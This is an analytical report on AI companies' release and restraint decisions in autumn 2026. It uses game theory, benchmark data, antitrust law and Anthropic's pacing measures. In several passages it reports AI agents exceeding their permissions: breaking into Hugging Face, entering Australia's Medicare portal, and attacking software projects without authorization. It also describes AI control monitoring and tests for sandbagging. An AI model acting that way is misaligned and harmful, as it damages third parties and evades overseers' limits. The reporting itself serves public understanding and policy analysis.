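If a third company releases its models regardless of what the other two do, some customers will go to it instead of waiting, so mutual restraint is worth only 3 to each of the first two. Releasing alone then gains a company 2 points and loses it only 1 in each later round, and the threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or two thirds. That estimate is a little high, since the third company would also take customers from anyone who released alone. If that lowered the payoff for releasing alone from 5 to 4, the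 threshold would be one half. In both cases, mutual restraint is harder to sustain than with two companies. Google, which announced two new Gemini 4 models in October, may be such a third company.

In the example, the two companies are also equals, which they were not. If Anthropic is already ahead, releasing alone might bring it 4.5 instead of 5, and its threshold falls to one fifth. For OpenAI, a truce that keeps it in second place might be worth 3 instead of 4, and its threshold rises to two thirds. Anthropic's lead therefore makes it more willing to wait but makes OpenAI less willing, and a truce needs both of them.

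OpenAI probably had not made a cooperative move for Anthropic to return. It had dropped a faulty model and told the public that it would use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6. Anthropic would have been reciprocating a single decision that OpenAI had made for its own reasons, with no promise about the next model. In a repeated game, that looks like a player holding back for one round and intending to release in the next.

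### If an accident would hurt both companies

So far the only downside of releasing has been that the other company may release too. Suppose each release also carries some risk of a serious accident that would hurt both companies, whoever caused it. Regulators might restrict all AI agents, for example, or frightened customers might stop using them. Suppose the expected loss to each company is 1.5 points per release, which could mean a 5% chance of losing 30 points. Subtracting this loss from both companies' points in the first table, once for each company that releases, gives a different game.

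| | OpenAI holds back | OpenAI releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic holds back** | 4, 4 | −1.5, 3.5 |
| **Anthropic releases** | 3.5, −1.5 | −1, −1 |

Anthropic now prefers to hold back if OpenAI does, because 4 is better than 3.5, but it still prefers to release if OpenAI releases. The outcome is therefore stable if both companies hold back or if both release, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. With these numbers, Anthropic should hold back if it thinks there is at least an even chance that OpenAI will.

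Which game the companies are in depends on the expected loss. Below 1 point, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1 and 2 points, it is an assurance game, and the companies need less trust in each other as the loss rises. Above 2 points, each company should hold back regardless of what the other does.

A warning that misbehaving agents endanger the whole industry implies that this cost is high. That seems right for very large accidents. But a company could profit from a rival's smaller accident, because a business that stops trusting OpenAI's agents after a breach may buy Anthropic's instead. In that case, the first table would be more accurate.

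Much of the damage would also fall on people outside both companies. When an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal, Australian patients had the most to lose, and their losses appear in neither table unless a court or regulator makes the company pay. This is a good argument for Jackson's side, because fines and liability would raise companies' own costs, possibly by enough to make restraint the better choice without any truce.

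### What the theory of technology races adds

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied a more dangerous kind of race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, giving up safety for speed. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that the world avoids disaster. Teams differ in "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

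Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, one is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. The trailing team can win only by setting its safety more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the trailing team could win with a level just under 0.4. Winning that way is worth almost 0.4 to it, whereas letting the leader win is worth only half of 0.6, or 0.3, so it lowers its safety and overtakes the leader. If the leader chooses 0.4, the trailing team can no longer gain by doing this. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by the enmity, here 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. At an enmity of 1 that level is only 0.2, and at an enmity of 0.2 the leader can be completely safe.

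This supports Mowshowitz's second premise, because a bigger lead allows more caution. But a lead alone is not enough, because the same lead allows five times as much safety when teams barely mind losing to each other as when they are bitter rivals. Adding teams can also make the race more dangerous, which fits Jackson's concern about Google, SpaceXAI and Meta.

In the paper's model, risk rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to win. Public rankings such as the Intelligence Index show roughly how companies' capabilities compare. Reciprocity instead requires companies to know what precautions the others are taking, which teams in the model never observe before choosing their own.

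The model fits autumn 2026 only loosely. It has a single race with a single winner, so no company can reward another's restraint in a later round. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, were releasing models every few weeks. The stakes were also much lower than in the model, because ranking first on an index brought a company only some extra sales. The model would fit much better if a company believed that its next system could build its own successors and leave every rival behind.

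Askell, Brundage and Hadfield addressed ordinary commercial competition in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that competition can push companies to spend too little on safety, and that this is a collective action problem companies can sometimes solve. They named five conditions that help, and four of them correspond to numbers in the first table:

- Shared upside means that mutual restraint is worth more (the 4).
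- Low exposure means that a company loses less if it holds back alone (the 0).
- Low advantage means that releasing alone gains less (the 5).
- Shared downside means that it is worse if everyone releases (the 2).
- High trust means that each company thinks the other is likely to cooperate.

In late September, two of these factors were more favorable than usual, but trust was weak. OpenAI had little exposure because it could still sell GPT-6.1 Sol without a new flagship. Anthropic arguably had little to gain from another release because it already had the top two models on the index.

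### Seeing what a rival has withheld

Releases are public, so a company that breaks a truce by selling a new model will be caught within minutes. It is harder to check whether a company is really withholding a powerful model. The company could exaggerate the abilities of a mediocre model, or claim to have one that doesn't exist, and ask its rivals to withhold their own models in return.

If OpenAI kept using the model internally, a rival that also held back its own release would lose sales and might fall behind in research. In the first example, if cheating goes unnoticed for one extra round, the cheater collects 5 points twice before the truce ends, and the threshold for *w* rises from 0.33 to about 0.58. Private research could go unnoticed for much longer than one round.

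Anthropic would also have to believe OpenAI's stated reason. Dropping the model because it was unsafe would be some evidence that OpenAI would do the same again, but dropping it because it was disappointing or too expensive to run would be little evidence of how OpenAI would treat a good model. OpenAI's internal tests were not enough to settle which reason was true. In one of them, GPT-6 Astra never strayed outside its permitted target, but the AI Security Institute then found it attacking software projects without permission. Both results can be accurate because the tests used different situations, but a rival could hardly rely on OpenAI's test alone. In OpenAI's favor, it disclosed nine misalignment incidents that same week, as Last Week in AI reported.

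An outside evaluator could help with both problems by testing the withheld model, confirming that it was a serious product with the stated faults, and checking how staff were using it, without passing the details to a competitor. The companies would have to give the evaluator access to unreleased models and internal records, and agree in advance on what it could publish. They would also need a condition for ending the restraint that others can check, such as the model passing a specific test run by a named institute, because "until it is safe" is too vague to hold a rival to.

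### Staying within competition law

Anthropic can decide on its own not to sell a model, even if it does so because OpenAI went first. American law generally permits companies to watch one another and act alike. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between two leading suppliers to keep their best products off the market would be an obvious target. European law also covers "concerted practices", in which competitors coordinate without reaching a formal agreement.

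Good intentions may not be a defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court held that a belief that competition is itself harmful cannot justify restraining it. AI companies could try to distinguish a narrow safety standard from a general pause, but that would be legally risky.

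Even a public offer can create antitrust problems. On a 2004 earnings call, Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, described how it would price its product and respond to its rival's behavior. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled the case in 2006. A statement such as "we will hold back our next Opus for as long as OpenAI holds back Astra" is uncomfortably similar in form.

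Anthropic's legally safest course would be to announce a delay based on its own safety criteria without mentioning OpenAI. OpenAI would then have to guess whether the delay was a response and whether releasing a new Astra would end it. A government could remove most of this difficulty by requiring the delay or by legally permitting companies to coordinate on safety. Reciprocity would then depend on the kind of public authority that Jackson wanted.

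## Google's Gemini 4 releases and the contest for first place

Google announced a new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, two days after OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, but hardly anyone could use Argon until the middle of October. The timing of the announcement made it look as if a third company had filled the gap at once, as people who doubted a truce between OpenAI and Anthropic would have predicted.

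### When Argon went on sale

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a Google post from 30 September, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced that the model was "rolling out soon". Schenck (2026) reported the same day, in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, that access was starting with a very limited group of testers who worked on cybersecurity defense. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post that the model was open to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Some writers date the launch to the announcement, in the week of OpenAI's decision, and others to the mid-October release.

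An announcement may persuade a business to delay signing with a competitor, but it brings in no revenue by itself. For 15 days after OpenAI's decision, most customers who wanted a better model than GPT-6 Astra could get one from Anthropic but not from Google.

Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) lists the model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens until 30 November, and $4 and $20 after that. Anthropic already charged $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5, and OpenAI already charged $2 and $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Google therefore seems to have been responding to the price cuts of late September, which it would have faced whether or not OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Astra.

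### How Argon compared

Gemini 4 Argon was a big recovery for Google. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a score of 53 on the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above the cheap Flash line. Argon came first on AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows, with 78%.

Customers choosing on overall score and cost still had little reason to leave OpenAI for Argon. At the introductory price, Argon cost $1.99 per index task, 60% of the cost of GPT-6 Astra but 2.7 times that of GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored only 1 point lower than Argon. At the standard price, Argon would cost $3.98 per task, more than Astra's $3.26, because it wrote 62,000 output tokens per task compared with Astra's 27,000.

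Argon's main advantage was that it guessed less. On AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge, it answered 50% of questions correctly and about 8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the other 42%. GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly and about 19% incorrectly, and declined 18%. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, Argon guessed on 15%, compared with 51% for Astra. A law firm that has to check every claim might well prefer Argon, while someone looking for ideas might prefer Astra.

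### What Google published about safety

Google published a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, on the day of the general release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), a long technical document, covers weapons and cybersecurity risks, testing by outside organizations, and whether the model recognizes tests or underperforms on purpose. It also covers "AI control", which means limiting the damage a model can do even if it turns out to have harmful goals.

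Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, describes one such measure on its page for the Gemini 4 models. The laboratory monitors Argon's written reasoning and actions, and stops the model when necessary. A model with GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would need this sort of safeguard. With it, a company could sell a model that occasionally exceeds its permissions, provided the monitor catches it in time. However, OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Astra's faults without giving scores, so outsiders can't tell whether Argon would have met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed.

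### A new version of the index

On 27 October, two weeks after Argon's release, Artificial Analysis updated its Intelligence Index to version 5. The new version has nine tests instead of ten and divides the score equally between knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Private questions or answers now account for 60% of the score, a majority for the first time.

The biggest additions are FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, each worth 15% of the score. FrontierCode has 132 tasks in real software projects, and models are graded on whether each project's maintainers would accept their changes. A change that fails any essential check scores zero. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks that a model must complete through the command line. Artificial Analysis dropped three tests, including GDPval-AA, a test of office work on which GPT-6 Astra had done badly.

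It also made some of the remaining tests harder. The physics test, CritPt, now leaves out 30 of its 70 questions because seven frontier models had solved them on all five attempts. A model that can answer those 30 and half of the other 40 would score 71% on the full set but 50% on the new one.

The effect on the rankings was large. The table lists each model's results at its highest effort setting, with Argon at its standard price. The older figures come from v4.3 and its minor revisions.

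| Model | Older score | v5 score | Older cost per task | v5 cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | $5.98 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | $3.26 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | 55 | $0.72 | $1.27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 | $3.98 | $7.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | 49 | $7.63 | $13.04 |

Three models that had tied at 53 ended up 8 points apart. Opus 5.5 happened to score 58 both times, though the tests were different.

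Argon had been level with GPT-6 Astra but fell 7 points behind, and the two new tests account for 4 of those points. Argon scored 25.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, according to 杨 (2026) in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews. Astra scored 42%. That gap of about 16 points, on a test worth 15% of the index, comes to 2.4 index points. Argon also trailed Astra by about 10 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which adds the other 1.6.

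By the end of October, Argon looked weaker than it had at launch, and clearly weaker than the cheap model OpenAI had released the day after it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Carbon takes first place

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, one day after the new index appeared. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a score of 59 for the model, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 57. Google had last held first place in April, when Gemini 3.1 Pro shared it with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026) from the Chinese business site Huxiu.

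Carbon led four of the nine tests, mostly in science, knowledge and reasoning, but it was not first in coding or office work. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates projects lasting several weeks, it was behind models from Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese company Moonshot. At its standard price, which was the same as Argon's, it cost $7.76 per task, less than Opus 5.5 but more than GPT-6 Astra.

Carbon's accuracy on the revised AA-Omniscience was 10 points higher than Argon's. Its hallucination rate was 11%, compared with 4% for Argon and 50% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The index gives accuracy twice the weight of avoiding hallucinations, so the higher accuracy added 1 point to Carbon's score and the higher hallucination rate subtracted about a third of a point.

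Carbon's 1-point lead is very small. In November, Artificial Analysis released v5.0.1, a minor revision to the index, on which Carbon scored 60 and Opus 5.5 scored 59. Such a revision can evidently change a model's score by as much as Carbon's lead.

Carbon was also slow. Huxiu reported that developers found it generated text two to four times more slowly. An average index task took about 36 minutes. A programmer waiting for an answer may prefer a slightly weaker model that finishes sooner.

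### Why customers had to wait again

Google first released Carbon to a selected group of cybersecurity defenders. It opened access on 10 November to developers, businesses and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan, which starts at $100 a month in the US (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). By then, Google had held first place for 13 days with a model that most customers could not use.

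Argon's delay had also lasted 13 days, and Google gave similar reasons both times for starting with defenders. Schenck reported that access to Argon would widen once Google was convinced the model was robust enough. Kitson (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model* that Argon's first users came through the Fairwind Program. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page, organizations such as governments, hospitals and telephone companies get early access so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools.

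None of this was a response to OpenAI. Google had launched Fairwind in early September, when SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* described one of the two models as available through the new program. Fairwind also addresses misuse by people rather than misbehavior by the model itself.

Two delays of the same length suggest a routine head start more than a wait for a particular test result. Cost may also have played a part. Huxiu reported that Google was developing a distilled version of Carbon, a smaller model trained to imitate it, to serve a billion users at an acceptable cost and speed. A company short of computing power has a commercial reason to limit access to a slow, expensive model, though the safety reason can also be true.

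Google got some benefit from its models while customers waited, because its engineers were already using Argon. On the day of the general release, Google said that engineers who used it submitted over 35% more code written by agents and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes. These are Google's own figures, and they may overstate Argon's effect if the keenest engineers were the first to try it.

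Google dropped the waiting period for its next frontier release, Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon was available to the public on 18 November, the day it launched. Neon scored 61, one point above Carbon, and cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. It took about 21 minutes to finish the average task. Perhaps Google saw less need to give defenders a head start on a model only slightly more capable than one already on sale.

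Even then, Neon ranked third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Both also outranked Carbon, so Google had sold the top-ranked model to the general public for at most a little over a week.

### Whether OpenAI's absence helped Google

Google did not build Gemini 4 in response to the withholding. It had already teased the model by 21 July, according to Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026), and the industry analyst Lundy wrote that summer in *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* that the model was in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. If anything, Google was late, as a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) described months of delays and a change of leadership at Google DeepMind. The News International's *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier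 model* (2026) says the launch followed the cancellation of Gemini 3.5 Pro.

Google may have brought the Argon announcement forward by a few days when it saw an opening. No known schedule names a launch day, so outsiders can't rule this out. But Google had strong reasons to announce Argon as soon as it could, and OpenAI and Anthropic had released five models in the previous eight days. As for Carbon, Huxiu noted that Google launched it about three hours before the quarterly earnings call of its parent company, Alphabet. The call explains the date much better than OpenAI's decision a month earlier. If the aim was to please investors, it didn't work, as Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10% at one point in after-hours trading on weak advertising revenue and a second consecutive quarter of negative free cash flow.

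GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have outranked Google's Argon if OpenAI had released it. GPT-6 Astra had already tied with Argon on the older index, so any overall improvement would have been enough to pass it, and GPT-6 Astra was already ahead on v5.

It is harder to say whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have beaten Carbon. To take first place, it would have needed to score at least 3 points more than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol had gained 4 points over GPT-6 Sol on the older index, and a similar gain would have put GPT-6.1 Astra at 61, though Sol and Astra may have improved in quite different ways. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent, which should help with the long tasks that make up much of v5. GPT-6.2 Astra did outrank Carbon in November, but OpenAI had several more weeks to work on it.

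The faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra's release would have lowered its score on the index only slightly, so a model can be too unreliable to sell and still rank first. One of the nine tests, AutomationBench-AA, does penalize rule-breaking. According to Artificial Analysis's methodology, a model scores zero on a task if it violates any of the task's guardrails, however much of the work it completes. But the test makes up only 5% of the index. If GPT-6.1 Astra had broken a guardrail in an extra tenth of the tasks, it would have lost at most half a point.

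OpenAI's decision may therefore have given Google a first place that it would not otherwise have had. The ranking brought Google some good headlines in late October, but it is much harder to connect to sales, because most customers could not use Carbon for 13 of the days that followed.

The sources for this report contain no good evidence that customers moved from OpenAI to Google because of the withholding. The launch reports compare scores, prices and access, which don't show who switched. Alphabet's third-quarter results showed rapid growth in its cloud business, but the quarter ended on 30 September, two days after OpenAI's decision and before Argon went on general sale. Fourth-quarter results will cover the months after the decision, but they will also reflect Google's half-price offer and its new models.

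Some customers were clearly interested in Gemini 4. Its web page quotes companies that tested the models and liked them, though product pages usually include such praise. One of the companies quoted, the legal publisher LexisNexis, says it evaluates models as part of a "multi-model approach". Such a company can start paying Google without dropping OpenAI, so a rise in Google's sales would not prove that OpenAI had lost any.

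### Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers

Jackson had expected Google, SpaceXAI and Meta to push past safety concerns to catch up. Their releases in these weeks don't show that they did, or that they held back in response to OpenAI. Meta's best model in the early September ranking was Muse Spark 1.3. By 27 October, its newer Muse Wonder was leading the index's test of long professional documents. SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.7 a week before OpenAI's decision, and Artificial Analysis still used that model when it compared Grok with Carbon on 28 October. Neither Meta nor SpaceXAI is known to have sped up or delayed a release because of GPT-6.1 Astra.

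When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. The Next Web, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible gain.

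Moonshot had a particular reason to remove dangerous knowledge during training, because it planned to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by 4 November. Anyone with enough computing power could then run the model privately, and Moonshot couldn't filter their requests or close their accounts, as Google and Anthropic can with their own models. Removing dangerous knowledge beforehand is one of the few precautions that still have some effect after publication, although a determined user could restore some of it by training the model further.

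The decision probably came before OpenAI's, since a developer has to choose training material well before a release. Kimi K3.1 Pro remained competitive despite it. The model scored 46 on the new index, 4 points below Argon, and on 27 October it had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

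## What Anthropic did in October and November

Anthropic did not visibly hold anything back in the first six weeks after OpenAI's decision became public. It released a much better everyday model on the day of the news and a new flagship on 9 November. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and put off training its next one. This looks like the restraint Mowshowitz had argued for, but it came two months later, and Amodei gave other reasons for it.

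### Two launches

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September at the same price as Sonnet 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), the model scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 10.3% for Sonnet 5, and came within two points of Opus 5.5 on the office work in GDPval-AA. It also used fewer tokens, which cut the cost of a task by up to 30%. Anthropic promised a cheaper model, Haiku 5.5, within weeks.

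Anyone could use Sonnet 5.5 without paying. Willison (2026), in *Claude Sonnet 5.5*, thought this was the most interesting thing about the model. ChatGPT's free users had Luna from the GPT-5.6 generation, so Anthropic now had a much more capable free product. This was an aggressive move against OpenAI, whose strength has always been the number of people who use ChatGPT. But it can't have been a response to the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, because Sonnet 5.5 was out by early afternoon in New York and the Wall Street Journal broke the story that evening.

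Anthropic judged Sonnet 5.5 about as good at hacking as Opus 5, so it gave a Sonnet model the cybersecurity filters and fallbacks of its top models for the first time. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sonnet 5.5 was also the first Sonnet with safeguards against distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. Unlike the cybersecurity filters, which protect the public, these safeguards mostly protect Anthropic's lead.

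The new flagship came out on 9 November in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model wrote up to 30% faster than its predecessor. In testing, the new model solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics at a lower price* (Gangwar, 2026) described it as much better than any model Anthropic had released before.

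As with earlier versions, Anthropic opened Fable to everyone because the model has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that need the model without those safeguards can apply for Mythos through either a cybersecurity or a life sciences verification program. Anthropic had recently expanded both programs, so access to its most dangerous models was widening that autumn.

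Anthropic gave ordinary customers Fable 5.2 on its first day, whereas Google made most of its customers wait 13 days for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic had also set its restrictions well before OpenAI's decision, to address a different problem, misuse by people. The clearest case of Anthropic holding back a flagship earlier in the year was involuntary. Gangwar recalled that government directives had forced the company to pull earlier Fable and Mythos models.

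### What Amodei meant by pacing

On 12 September, 16 days before OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for the whole industry to slow down. His first reason was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). His second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, attacking targets unrelated to their task. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could hijack computers across the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

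Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had done so. He stressed that this did not mean halting training or technical progress. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers by studying them. Current models do show such behavior. He believed that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

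He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, who can check whether a company is keeping its promises but do not slow it down. The limits on progress depended on rivals, and also on governments because Amodei expected some forms of coordination to be legally difficult. In September, Amodei wanted all the companies to slow down together, which he wrote would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He did not promise that Anthropic would slow down first.

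*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted favorable responses to the idea from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX. The newsletter article *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reported that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. Agreeing with the essay did not commit the companies to anything, and all of them went on releasing models.

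### METR's finding and Anthropic's threshold

On 5 November, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published evidence for Amodei's first worry. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* drew on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

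METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said publishing it could help other developers speed up. That is a plausible safety reason, but withholding the evidence also helps Anthropic stay ahead, so we can infer little from the redactions about whether the company was willing to give anything up.

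Four days later, Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that this was the company's first release since METR's assessment.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said this was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. That claim is more cautious than that of METR, which thought AI had probably already caused most of a doubling in speed.

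The statement gives investors reasons for both optimism and concern. A company whose models help build better models may pull ahead of its competitors, but it may also attract regulation or lose control of something. Under Anthropic's own policy, the company had reached the point where that danger needed special attention.

### Selling shares while asking for a slowdown

Anthropic filed for its share sale in the last week of October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that the sale raised $81 billion, making it the largest initial public offering on record.

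Karpf had raised the conflict of interest in September. He pointed out that Amodei was calling for a slower race while Anthropic was winning it, and that the company was preparing to sell shares, putting together two profitable quarters in a row and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. If everyone slows down, the leader keeps its lead. Karpf's main objection was that the industry should not police itself, however sincere Amodei was.

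The offering gave Anthropic a strong reason to keep releasing models through October and early November. It launched a better and cheaper flagship ten days before its shares began trading, and Amodei announced the delays 11 days after they did. The training run he postponed had been due to start in November, so he may have decided to postpone it only a few weeks before the announcement, but a cynic would say that Anthropic chose to promote its growth to investors before telling them about the delays.

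Investors did not seem to mind the pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened on 30 November. Parekh cited a Reuters report that they were up about 8% in early trading, at $98.85, after dipping below the offer price of $83 the week before.

If restraint raises a company's share price, it costs less than people usually assume. But one morning's trading is weak evidence that it does. Rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, and some investors may have been buying because of them. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated. Shareholders may also have welcomed the delay because they expected it to calm regulators or because they thought six weeks was too short to matter.

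Anthropic was also under pressure to slow down. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Nolan suggested that some of Amodei's proposals were meant to address such concerns. That would explain their timing more directly than OpenAI's decision two months earlier.

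### The delays Amodei announced

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei again rejected stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but said that companies had to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. By then, Anthropic had taken several steps on its own, which Parekh says Amodei described as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

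| Anthropic's step | Size or duration | What it mainly slows |
|---|---|---|
| Starting to pretrain the next model later | At least six weeks, from November to January | Development |
| Waiting before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | 14 days | Development |
| Moving technical staff to safety and security | Dozens so far, with more than 100 to follow | Development |
| Limiting staff use of one frontier model | While testing continued and controls improved | Development |
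| Pausing general release of new frontier models | Until misuse classifiers improve | Release |
| Giving outside evaluators employee-like access | Ongoing | Neither |

Press coverage often confused a delay in pretraining with a delay in release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote as if the six weeks applied to the release of a finished model, and Nolan's headline gives the same impression. The delay applies only to the start of pretraining. Customers kept every model they already had, as Rojas (2026) explained in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

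The pause in general release was a separate measure, and the one most like OpenAI's withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its misuse classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content, were not good enough for more capable models. The reason was again misuse rather than misbehavior by the model itself.

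How much that pause mattered depends on when it began, and "recently" could mean before or after 9 November. If it began before, Fable 5.2 may have been one of the launches Anthropic pushed back, and customers would have waited some weeks longer for a better model just when OpenAI was weakest. If it began later, Anthropic already had a new flagship on sale when it paused.

Limiting a model's use inside the company is a more serious sacrifice, because it also slows work on later models. Anthropic said it had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. OpenAI had not said whether its own staff could still use GPT-6.1 Astra.

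Moving more than 100 people off the teams that make models more capable could matter as much as any of the delays. Parekh reported that they included several of the most senior leaders. Such people are hard to replace, and unlike a delay with an end date, their absence slows the work for as long as they are away. Nolan described the earlier transfers of dozens of staff as indefinite.

Johnson says the outside evaluators come from METR, SecureBio and Accenture. They could make it easier to verify a truce between AI companies. An evaluator inside Anthropic should be able to tell whether the training run was ready in November and whether staff left the new model alone for 14 days.

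### How much time the delays buy

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei thought a six-week delay was "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it was giving up half of it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, that Anthropic wanted the time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, and that it would wait longer if he was not satisfied by January.

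Six weeks looks much smaller when compared with the acceleration that METR had found. Suppose Anthropic works at twice its old speed for a year but makes no progress for six weeks. The other 46 weeks bring as much progress as 92 weeks did before, so over the year the company still moves about 77% faster than it used to. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers can keep improving existing models while they wait to pretrain the next one, and they can use the computers reserved for the training run for other work.

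The rule that drew the most scorn was the 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety and security work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near a cliff in thick fog. After reading the new essay, he thought slowing to 85 km/h would have been a more accurate comparison.

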